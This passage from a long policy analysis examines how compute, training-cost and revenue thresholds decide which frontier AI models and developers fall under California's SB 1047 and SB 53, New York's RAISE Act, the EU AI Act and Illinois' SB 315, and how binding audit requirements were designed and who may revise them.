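A fixed threshold can give warning that a new capability has arrived, an important advantage that the table understates. The companies that spend the most on training usually reach a new capability first, and their training runs are well above any plausible threshold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that efficiency spreads existing capabilities to more developers but also lets the largest investors discover new ones first. The fixed threshold fails later, when smaller developers can reproduce the capability, but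 by then governments may have had a year or two to prepare.

If the threshold is revised once a year and progress is threefold a year, a threshold that is exactly right on January 1 is three times too high by the end of December. In practice it would be wrong from the start, because the agency has to gather evidence, write a draft and wait for the board. If nine months pass between the evidence and the new rule, the threshold is 2.3 times too high when it takes effect and 6.8 times too high just before the next revision. With sixfold progress, those figures are 3.8 and 23. The agency could correct for this by aiming at the level it expects a year later, but it would then be relying on forecasts, and AI experts' forecasts have more often been too low than too high.

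Lowering the threshold further would avoid most of these misses but cover many more models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, compared with 45 to 148 above 10^26. If they are right, lowering California's threshold to about 10^25 would roughly double the number of models above it. Lowering it to 2.8 × 10^24 would add even more, but under threefold progress, the added models below 1.1 × 10^25 would lack the capability the rule was meant to catch.

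Kumar and Manning also tested a moving definition, which covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. That would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit a regulator with a small staff. But the threshold would rise as training runs grew, when in this example it needs to fall because a given danger takes less and less compute to produce.

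### The veto message and the case against compute

In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected to selecting models by their size and cost, not to the specific figure of 10^26. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

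The message mentions the board but does not discuss the yearly revision, which addressed part of the first objection. The agency could have lowered the threshold to cover smaller general-purpose models, but it would have had more trouble with specialized ones because the bill provided for a single threshold for all new models. A number low enough to cover a small biological model would also have put many harmless chatbots over the compute threshold. Biden's executive order had avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general figure.

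Newsom's second objection is less convincing against this bill. If a model can guide someone through making a weapon, the danger comes from whoever has access to it, even if most customers use it to summarize emails. The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, and for the most capable models, which suggests that regulating uses and regulating models can work together, although a developer then has to comply with both sets of rules.

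Technical changes since the veto have strengthened the first objection. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The usual formula puts the training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported scores in mathematics and programming close to those of OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of the time.

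DeepSeek also showed that some of this ability can be passed to other models with little compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on a competition mathematics test. This step took a tiny fraction of the compute used to create R1, so a threshold that counts only the smaller model's training leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

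Models can also gain ability after training by using more computation to answer each question (inference-time computation). A model may fail a problem when it answers immediately but solve it after producing thousands of words of intermediate reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. The Hugging Face incident is another example, because a model's training compute is the same whether its developer runs one copy or 700.

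Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, present compute as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. A developer can estimate compute before training, a regulator can check it with fairly simple records, and a threshold excludes the thousands of small developers who have no prospect of building a frontier model. No other measure has all these advantages. A test of dangerous capabilities is closer to the actual risk, but developers can run it only after training the model, and by then thieves could already have copied it.

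In the best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends making them dynamic and combining compute with other indicators of risk. Her position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the titles suggest, since neither side defends using a fixed number alone.

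How a law treats the models its compute threshold misses then matters more than how well compute tracks risk on average. SB 1047 had no second test, so a model below the threshold would have stayed outside the law until the agency and the board lowered the threshold for everyone. The EU's law also allows a regulator to designate individual models below its threshold, and the EU's panel can call for a designation. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen below both thresholds, but only the EU's law would have allowed a regulator to cover that model alone. On this point, Newsom's criticism applies more to the bill he vetoed than to compute thresholds in general.

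### Planning a run under a moving threshold

An adjustable threshold makes it harder for developers to know whether the law will cover a model. Suppose a company begins a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in November 2026, costing $160 million and due to finish in February. The run starts below the threshold, so the company has no duties. In January a regulation lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25. SB 1047's definition had no exemption for models already trained or in training, so in February the company would have a covered model without having prepared the safety protocol that the bill required before training.

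A sensible regulation would have included a transition period, but the bill did not require one. A cautious developer would probably have followed the pre-training rules whenever its planned run was within a factor of two or three of the current threshold, so in practice the law would have affected runs well below it. Supporters might welcome that, but companies near the threshold might have paid for precautions they turned out not to need. The agency could have reduced the uncertainty by announcing a likely range for the next two years along with each new threshold.

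The problem is greater for companies that publish their models' weights (parameters) for anyone to download and run. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) requires a yearly compliance statement for as long as a covered model remains in public use or available for it. An open model may remain available indefinitely because other people keep copies. If a lower threshold covered a two-year-old model, its developer could face yearly statements and audits with no obvious end date. The developer would not have had to shut down other people's copies, because the shutdown duty applied only to models under its own control, but it also could not have added safeguards to those copies.

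Exempting models already released would have removed this burden, with little harm to safety where the developer can no longer change anything. In the EU, an open model that exceeds the threshold loses its exemption from some of the Act's documentation duties, so developers of open models there also have a particular reason to track changes to the threshold.

### Staying just below the line

Companies in other fields adjust to legal thresholds. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of French firms with just under 50 employees, the size at which many labor regulations begin to apply. An AI developer could likewise stop a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to stay under the threshold. The leading companies have little reason to do this, since they compete on capability and already train far above the threshold.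 A second-tier developer has more reason to if the extra compute would make its model only slightly better.

A company might also try to avoid a threshold by splitting up the training. It could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, stop, and then train it further with 2 × 10^25, hoping that neither step counts as passing the threshold. SB 1047 gave the agency a reasonable response, because it defined fine-tuning as further training of a *covered* model. The first model was not covered, so the agency could have argued that the second step was part of the original training, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The EU's wording is clearer because it counts "cumulative" compute. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count compute used to generate synthetic training data, which limits another way to avoid the threshold.

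Rules for counting compute are useful only if someone can check the count. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. Cloud companies could then have helped spot undeclared runs, but not those of a developer that trained in its own data center. In an open letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties in the EU still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute.

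Companies still have an incentive to stay under a lowered threshold, and if it changes on a predictable date each year, they also have a reason to rush training runs through before then. The power to designate a model works better against deliberate avoidance, because a company that stays just below the threshold can't be sure it will avoid regulation.

### Lobbying over the number

Under SB 1047, a company could have tried to influence the agency's draft or the board's vote. Changing the compute threshold would have required both, so anyone who wanted to keep the existing threshold would only have had to stop the vote, which had no deadline.

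It is less obvious who gains from delay. Gains in efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold, but training runs are also growing. Epoch AI estimates that those for frontier models grow by four to five times a year, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. Companies approaching 10^26 for the first time would have lobbied to raise the threshold, and safety groups would have lobbied to lower it. A deadlocked board would have left it unchanged, which neither group wanted. A developer already far above the threshold would have had the same duties either way, and might quietly have preferred a lower one that also applied to its rivals.

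The companies would have had an advantage in these arguments because they know best how much compute a given capability now takes. A developer that had cut the compute needed to a fifth would have had no reason to disclose this, and the bill gave the board no right to ask. Academic experts could have made their own estimates from open models, whose developers often publish training details, but these estimates would have been late to reflect methods that the leading companies kept secret.

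In the EU, lobbyists seeking to influence the threshold target the Commission first, then the Parliament and the member states, which can block a delegated act but cannot amend it. A national government has an interest in keeping the threshold where it is if a promising AI company in its country has a model just below 10^25 FLOP. The panel's members have no vote on the delegated act. They can publish their advice on the threshold, which would at least oblige the Commission to defend its choice in public if it chose a different one. They can also send an alert about the company's model without waiting for the threshold to change.

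## Power to change cost and revenue thresholds

Under SB 1047, a model would have had to pass both a compute threshold and a cost threshold to be covered. The board could have approved a much lower compute threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million of computing power for a new model and $10 million for fine-tuning, so cheaper models would have stayed exempt. California and New York have since switched to a revenue threshold of $500 million, which only their legislatures can change.

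### The figures the board could not change

Summaries of the bill often leave this limit unclear. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that the board would have adopted regulations "to update the scope of models covered by SB 1047". Those regulations could have updated only the compute thresholds. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the definition of a covered model from 2027 leaves the compute figures to the Government Operations Agency but specifies the dollar amounts.

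In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded to critics who thought California's SB 1047 would burden start-ups. It wrote that the bill's $100 million threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". The fixed amount let supporters promise that no regulator could later extend the bill to companies training cheap models. The bill had no cost threshold for fine-tuning at that stage, but the final text added one.

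The only automatic change was an annual adjustment for inflation. From 2026, the amounts would have followed California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. That index tracks things like rent and groceries, so it is a poor measure of the price of computing. With inflation at 3 percent, $100 million would have become about $113 million after four adjustments, even if the price of computing had halved.

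The cost threshold also left a gap in the rules on modified models. Read literally, the bill treats a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of a covered model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, since cheap fine-tuning is a common way to strip the safeguards from an open model. But the agency could not have corrected the amount by regulation, even with the board's approval.

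### When cheap computing cancels a lower threshold

The law covered a model only if it passed both tests, so the stricter one determined whether the law applied. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second when it runs at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $139 million and the law would cover the model. At $1, it would cost $69 million and the law would not cover the model, although the model would be just as dangerous.

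| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Run that costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $3.53 | $245 million | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.74 | $190 million | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last column gives the lowest compute threshold that would have any effect. At $2 an hour, the board could approve a threshold of 5 × 10^25, but runs between that figure and 7.2 × 10^25 would still cost too little to be covered. At $1 an hour, even the original threshold of 10^26 has no effect, because every run below 1.4 × 10^26 is exempt on cost. Better training methods make this problem worse, since they move dangerous capabilities into smaller and cheaper runs.

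The two highest prices in the table are market prices from mid-October 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) took the lower one from an index of transactions at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. The higher one is the median of 36 advertised rates. At either price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have easily exceeded the cost threshold. The lower price would have to fall by nearly half, to below $1.44, before the threshold exempted the run.

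Chip rental prices rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that H100 rents had increased 35 percent since January and rents for the newer B200 had increased 120 percent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts an earlier rise in H100 rents at 40 percent and attributes it to a surge in demand from AI companies. The cost threshold would therefore have been less of an obstacle to the board this year than if prices had fallen, as is usually assumed.

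The cost of computation depends on both a chip's hourly rent and how much work it does in an hour, and newer chips do more. According to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), the trading platform Ornn priced an H100 at $3.28 an hour and a B200 at $6.75 on September 7. If the B200 does 2.25 times as much useful arithmetic, which is roughly what its specifications imply, 10^26 FLOP would have cost about $228 million on H100s and $208 million on B200s, a saving of less than a tenth.

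That saving should grow if the shortage of new chips ends. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median listed price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, while the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The listings changed over that period, so these figures are only a rough guide. A legislature writing a law to last ten years should still expect a given amount of computation to get cheaper, even if it can't say when.

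### Which price, and the cost of what?

SB 1047 based training cost on average cloud prices when training began, and let the developer make a reasonable estimate of those prices. Using market prices keeps a discount from exempting a model. If the rule used what the developer paid instead, a cloud company that owns part of an AI laboratory could exempt the laboratory's models by selling it computing at a token price.

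"Average" can mean several things. Suppose the board has approved a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a developer starts a run of 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s in mid-October 2026. The run costs $97 million at the transaction price and $125 million at the advertised price. The developer could defend either figure as a reasonable assessment, but the model is a covered model only under the higher one.

The cost of a training run also depends on when it starts. Ornn's H100 price was $2.69 in early August, according to 정, and rose 22 percent in a month. The same run would have cost $95 million if started in August and $116 million if started in September. A developer near the cost threshold could wait for prices to dip, train the model, and remain outside the law's scope after prices recovered.

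Quoted prices vary even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists H100 rents from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 for immediate access at the largest cloud companies. 10^26 FLOP costs $96 million at the lowest price and $853 million at the highest. A court would probably reject either extreme as an "average", but it would have to decide which providers and contract lengths to count. A company that trains on chips of its own design, which nobody else rents out, might have no market price to use.

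A published price index would settle most of this. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces with surveys of longer contracts, and produces an hourly figure for each type of chip. SB 1047 could have let the board name an index, but it gave neither the board nor the agency any stated power over how developers calculated cost. The Attorney General could have challenged a developer's assessment in court as unreasonable. The bill also used the same market price to cap the fine for a harmful violation, so developers would have had two reasons to prefer a low price.

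The bill counted only the computing power used to train the model, so it seems to have excluded failed runs, early experiments, salaries and data, which can make up a large part of a model's cost. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for its V3 model was similarly narrow. The company multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed $2 an hour, and stated that the result left out its earlier research and experiments.

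A broader count of costs would be more accurate but easier to manipulate. Companies share researchers and licensed data between models, so their accountants would have to divide these costs and could assign as much as possible to models safely above or below the threshold. If a developer spends $60 million on a training run that breaks down, fixes the fault and spends another $60 million, it could also argue that the first run produced a different model.

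These difficulties help explain why cost thresholds have lost favor. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Governor Newsom set up after his veto, preferred compute thresholds partly because monetary cost is hard to calibrate across developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this view in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53.

### Regulating companies by their revenue

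A revenue threshold applies to the company rather than the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) combines one with a compute threshold. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

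| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | | Yes |
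| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | | Yes |

The last row matters most because revenue determines whether the state can impose these fines, as well as how much a company must publish. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue breaks the law if it fails to report an incident, but the state cannot fine it under the penalty section, which covers only large frontier developers.

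This design removes the problem with SB 1047's two tests. A training run of 10^26 FLOP produces a frontier model whether it costs $190 million or $69 million, so the law still covers the model when computing gets cheaper. But cheaper computing also lets companies with less revenue train frontier models, and those companies have lighter duties.

Revenue has practical advantages over cost as a threshold. A company knows its revenue for the previous year before it starts training, and accountants have usually checked the figure for other reasons. Counting the revenue of affiliates, such as parent companies and others under common control, stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales. Companies could still shift a contract from December to January to stay under $500 million for another year, but few would turn down much revenue to avoid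 publishing a safety framework.

Regulating companies rather than individual models can also be defended on principle. Some dangers come more from how a company works than from any one model, such as poor protection against theft or careless use of unreleased models by its own staff. A company with good security for one model probably has it for the others. A safety team costs about the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a million, so a large company can afford one more easily.

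SB 53's requirements depend partly on the company and partly on the model. A large frontier developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so a company with billions in revenue can leave out a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A law based entirely on the company would cover that model too, but it would need a rule for excluding trivial AI systems.

The main objection to a revenue threshold is that a laboratory's revenue has no fixed relation to what it can build. A company could raise $5 billion from investors, train one of the world's most capable models for internal use and sell nothing. If no investor controlled the company, the investors' revenues would not count towards the threshold. The company would have the lighter duties under SB 53 and would not have to tell the state anything about the risks of using the model internally unless an incident occurred.

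### How SB 53 lost its adjustment power

SB 53 originally had a compute threshold but no dollar figure. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* contrasted it with New York's RAISE Act, which at the time applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training.

California's bill also gave the Attorney General more power over its scope than SB 1047 had given the agency and the board. Under the July 8, 2025 version, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined "large developer" from 2027 on. The Attorney General could presumably have replaced the compute threshold with a different measure, and no board would have had to approve the new definition.

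To protect smaller companies, the bill limited this power. It required the Attorney General to report promptly to the legislature, with a proposal, after finding that developers who were poorly funded or well behind the frontier might create a substantial catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could not regulate these developers without a new law.

The $100 million revenue threshold was added that month. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that it would spare small start-ups and address the working group's doubts about relying on compute alone. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently proposed a transparency law with the same figure.

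In early September, amendments raised the threshold to $500 million, created the two levels of duties and removed the Attorney General's rule-making power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Others included dropping the audit requirement and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to a CalMatters hearing transcript, Senator Wiener stressed that companies under the new threshold would still have to disclose basic safety details.

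Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on any changes needed to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer. It must consult outside groups, as SB 1047's agency would have done. It must also favor simple definitions that outsiders can check and that let a company determine early whether the law applies to it. If federal law adopts a definition, the department must follow it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

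The department can recommend much more than SB 1047's board could have approved. According to the committee's analysis, the department is expected to consider tests based on what models can do, and the law directs it to aim the large-developer definition at "well-resourced frontier developers". That wording would support a test based on funding or research spending, which could cover the company that has $5 billion and no sales. But the legislature must adopt any update, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out. The law doesn't require legislators to vote on the report, so they can ignore it.

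SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold is not adjusted for inflation. At 3 percent annual inflation, it would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the heavier duties would gradually reach smaller companies without anyone deciding to extend them.

### What New York's new office may change

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, has almost the same definitions as SB 53. It sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP and the revenue threshold at $500 million, again counting affiliates. Illinois' SB 315 uses the same revenue figure for its audits. The RAISE Act adds an office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules.

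The office may adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring information after a critical safety incident and requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. Other sections let the office decide what goes into the disclosure statements that large developers must file, and accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports.

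None of these powers mentions the definitions. The act states the two thresholds as fixed numbers, and a power to implement a law does not normally include a power to rewrite it. The act also has a separate route for such changes, since from 2028 the office must send the Governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any "recommended updates to this article". The office would have less need to recommend changes to the thresholds if it could make them itself.

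The office could still affect which companies meet the thresholds. The act doesn't explain whether "gross revenues" include investment income or research grants, or how to count compute that a developer uses to generate training data. A rule on either point would implement the definition without changing the threshold, but could decide whether a company close to the threshold meets it.

The New York office could probably also weaken the protection that the revenue threshold gives smaller developers. The clause on additional reporting requirements isn't limited to large developers, so the office could try to make a smaller frontier developer publish its safety framework. Such a rule would be difficult to enforce, because New York's civil penalties, like California's, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer could also argue that the legislature had deliberately reserved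 this duty for larger ones.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar threshold | $100 million to train, $10 million to fine-tune | $500 million yearly revenue | $500 million yearly revenue |
| Effect of passing it | The law applies, if the model also passes the compute threshold | Heavier duties and civil penalties | Heavier duties, civil penalties and a share of the office's costs |
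| Adjusted for inflation | Yes | No | No |
| Who can change the compute threshold | Agency, with the board's approval | Legislature | Legislature |
| Who can change the dollar threshold | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Official advice on changes | None required | Department of Technology, yearly by January 1, 2027 | The new office, yearly from 2028 |

Large developers in New York share the cost of the office in proportions that the Department of Financial Services calculates, which gives them an unusual financial interest in the threshold. If the office cost $10 million a year and the companies paid equally, each would owe $2 million if there were five of them and $1 million if there were ten. Lowering the threshold would therefore save money for companies already far above $500 million, while their smaller rivals would take on the heavier duties.

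### What a board could do with the dollar figures

If a new bill also let a board like SB 1047's change these amounts, small developers would face the risk that the board would extend the law to much cheaper models. At $2.74 an hour, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million on the same chip. To cover such a model, California would have had to lower its compute threshold by 90 percent and its cost threshold by more than 80 percent. A $1 million compliance cost would add about 5 percent to the cost of that run, compared with 1 percent for a $100 million run.

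Companies in SB 53's lighter category are small by revenue, but each has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, computing worth roughly $190 million at October's price. Companies that fine-tune another company's frontier model are generally outside SB 53, because a frontier developer must itself use, or plan to use, that much compute. A board could therefore lower the revenue threshold a long way without reaching most of the AI industry.

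A board influenced by the largest companies would be a greater threat to new entrants. Those companies already carry the heavier duties, so cutting the revenue threshold to $50 million would add nothing to their duties but would burden any rival that had just begun to sell its models. A board that wanted to help new entrants could raise the threshold instead, but this might exempt a company just when it was growing too fast to manage its own safety.

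AI companies can grow quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. Both states use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $200 million in 2026 would keep its lighter duties throughout 2027, even if it was earning billions by March. The board would need the power to use a more recent period, such as the last two quarters, because changing the $500 million threshold would be a poor remedy.

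A revenue threshold above zero cannot cover a well-funded company that has no revenue, and a threshold of zero would treat almost every frontier developer alike. To cover such a company, the board would need the power to add another measure, such as yearly spending on AI research. Research spending is harder to check than revenue, especially at a large technology company whose researchers also work on search or advertising, but those companies would exceed the revenue threshold anyway. The spending is easier to check at a laboratory that does only AI research, because it makes up most of the budget.

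A legislature could let an expert board change the thresholds and still protect small developers by setting limits in the statute. It could, for example, let the board move the cost threshold between $20 million and $200 million, with a year's notice, and add a spending test for companies that spend more than $500 million a year on AI research. Start-ups would know the lowest cost threshold that could apply to them, and the legislature would not have to pass a new law if chip prices halved.

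The July 2025 version of SB 53 had part of this design because it let the Attorney General update the definition but not extend it to poorly funded companies. It also required a prompt warning to the legislature if those companies became dangerous. The enacted law states in its findings that smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it requires the Department of Technology to report only once a year.

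## Power to set binding audit requirements

SB 1047's board would also have voted on the rules for auditors, which would have determined how closely an outsider examined each covered developer. Illinois has since required audits of large frontier developers, and California has begun to regulate AI auditors, but neither state gives a board a vote on the rules.

### The audit in SB 1047

The California bill would have required the developer of a covered model to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026. The audit covered only one section of the bill, but that section contained almost all of the developer's duties, from protecting the model against theft to not releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To check compliance with the release ban, the auditor would have had to form a view on how dangerous the model was, as well as check whether the developer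 had followed its own safety protocol.

If the auditor found a failure, the report had to include any recommendations for fixing it. The developer then had to publish a copy, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and keep the full version for as long as the model was available plus five years.

An unfavorable audit report would not have stopped a release. The developer could have kept selling the model while the Attorney General decided whether to sue.

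The bill would generally not have punished an auditor's honest mistake, but its penalties for an auditor's intentional or reckless violations are unclear. It sets a maximum of $50,000 for a first violation by the operator of a computing cluster and $100,000 for "any subsequent violation", but gives no separate figure for an auditor's first violation. Only the $10 million limit on related violations clearly applies to that first violation.

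The drafters also got two cross-references wrong. One required auditors to follow the regulations on compute thresholds instead of those on audits. The other made auditors liable for breaching the paragraph on publication, which is the developer's responsibility. The drafters evidently meant the next paragraph, which forbids auditors from knowingly misrepresenting facts. Neither error would have mattered much, because the penalties also covered intentional breaches of the other audit provisions and of the agency's regulations.

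### Audits a year before the rules

The July 2024 version of the bill scheduled the first audits for 2028. The final text moved them up to 2026 but gave the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2027 to issue "binding auditing requirements". Throughout 2026, auditors would have had only the bill's instruction to follow "best practices for auditors". Few such practices existed for frontier models, so each auditor could have decided how many safety tests to repeat and which employees to interview. Two developers could have published similar reports based on very different amounts of auditing.

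The gap might have lasted longer, since the board had no deadline for approving the rules. If the board rejected a new compute threshold, the old one stayed in force, but rejecting the first audit rules would have left auditors with almost nothing to follow. A member who thought the draft too weak would have had to weigh that against another year without rules. The agency had to issue regulations every year, and a later rejection would presumably have left the previous year's version in place.

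The bill did not require the agency to study the 2026 reports, which could have made the first year a trial by showing where auditors struggled. The agency would also have had to draft rules for January 2027 before many of those reports were finished.

The rules also had to be consistent, "at a minimum", with guidance from the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A court would probably have treated the center as the institute's successor, so the name change alone would have had little effect on this requirement.

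The dependence on federal guidance is a more serious weakness. The phrase "at a minimum" suggests that California could have required more than the federal bodies did, but it could not have contradicted them. If a later administration had issued guidance that auditors should rely on developers' own test results, a California rule requiring auditors to repeat the tests would have been open to challenge, even if the board's experts supported it.

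### Accrediting auditors or regulating audits

The June 2024 version relied on accrediting auditors. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Frontier Model Division would have granted accreditation for three years at a time, with a possible extension.

Accreditation lets a regulator examine an audit firm before it starts work, and refuse to renew the accreditation of a careless one. Under the bill's final text, any firm could have offered audits. The agency's rules had to ensure the "integrity" and "independence" of audits, so it could presumably have set minimum qualifications. But the bill created no procedure for checking a firm in advance, which left the state to sue afterwards.

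The legislature dropped the certificate that developers would have needed from 2028, which would have allowed an auditor to hold up a release. That is a stronger safeguard than a report, but it works badly when auditors are scarce. If the division had accredited only two firms by January 2028, a developer with a finished model might have waited months for an appointment, and the auditor would have been under heavy pressure to sign.

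### Illinois requires audits and borrows the standards

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 in July 2026, on the 6th according to DLA Piper (2026) and on the 7th according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirement to hire an auditor applies only from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that qualifies on January 1, 2029 has until April 1 of that year to hire one.

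The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls, meaning the procedures and staff meant to keep it in compliance. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which compared the bill with California's, the auditor's report must present its findings, name the personnel involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods used and the information reviewed. These details would let an outsider judge how thorough an audit was, but the developer has to publish only a high-level summary. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report.

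Illinois has no board or agency that writes rules for these audits. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to the accounting profession's rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the result. An accounting firm could use those rules to check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, but not whether the tests would detect a model that could help someone grow a pathogen.

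The law partly fills this gap by requiring auditors to have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. "Generally accepted" standards can also improve without a new statute. But mostly auditors and their clients will decide which standards count as accepted, at least until the Attorney General challenges an audit in court. The law's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

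Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is accurate for how compliance is reported, but the developer still writes the safety framework that the auditor uses to check compliance.

### California regulates auditors and leaves audits voluntary

According to CalMatters, the signed version of SB 813 requires firms that ask the Government Operations Agency to designate them as IVOs to show their qualifications and disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they employ enough technical experts and stay independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

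The companion law covers a wider group of auditors. It requires the agency to set up a public registry by January 1, 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered AI audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

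- They may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment.
- They may not review their own work, such as a control they designed for the same client.
- Individuals may not look for a job with the client during the audit.
- Individuals may not audit a subject for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.

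An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law lets them join immediately.

The agency may add professional standards on independence, competence and conduct, and may adopt regulations to carry out the law. This is close to the power SB 1047 would have given the same agency, except that no board has to approve the results. But licensed accountants and their firms count as meeting all the independence and conduct rules, including any the agency adds, if they follow their own profession's standards. If an accounting firm breaks the law, the state accountancy board investigates. The largest firms likely to enter this market could therefore fall outside the agency's own standards.

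Like SB 813, AB 1405 leaves audits voluntary. A developer that dislikes the rules can decline to be audited, though a customer or insurer might insist on an audit.

### Licensed auditors and Anthropic's proposal

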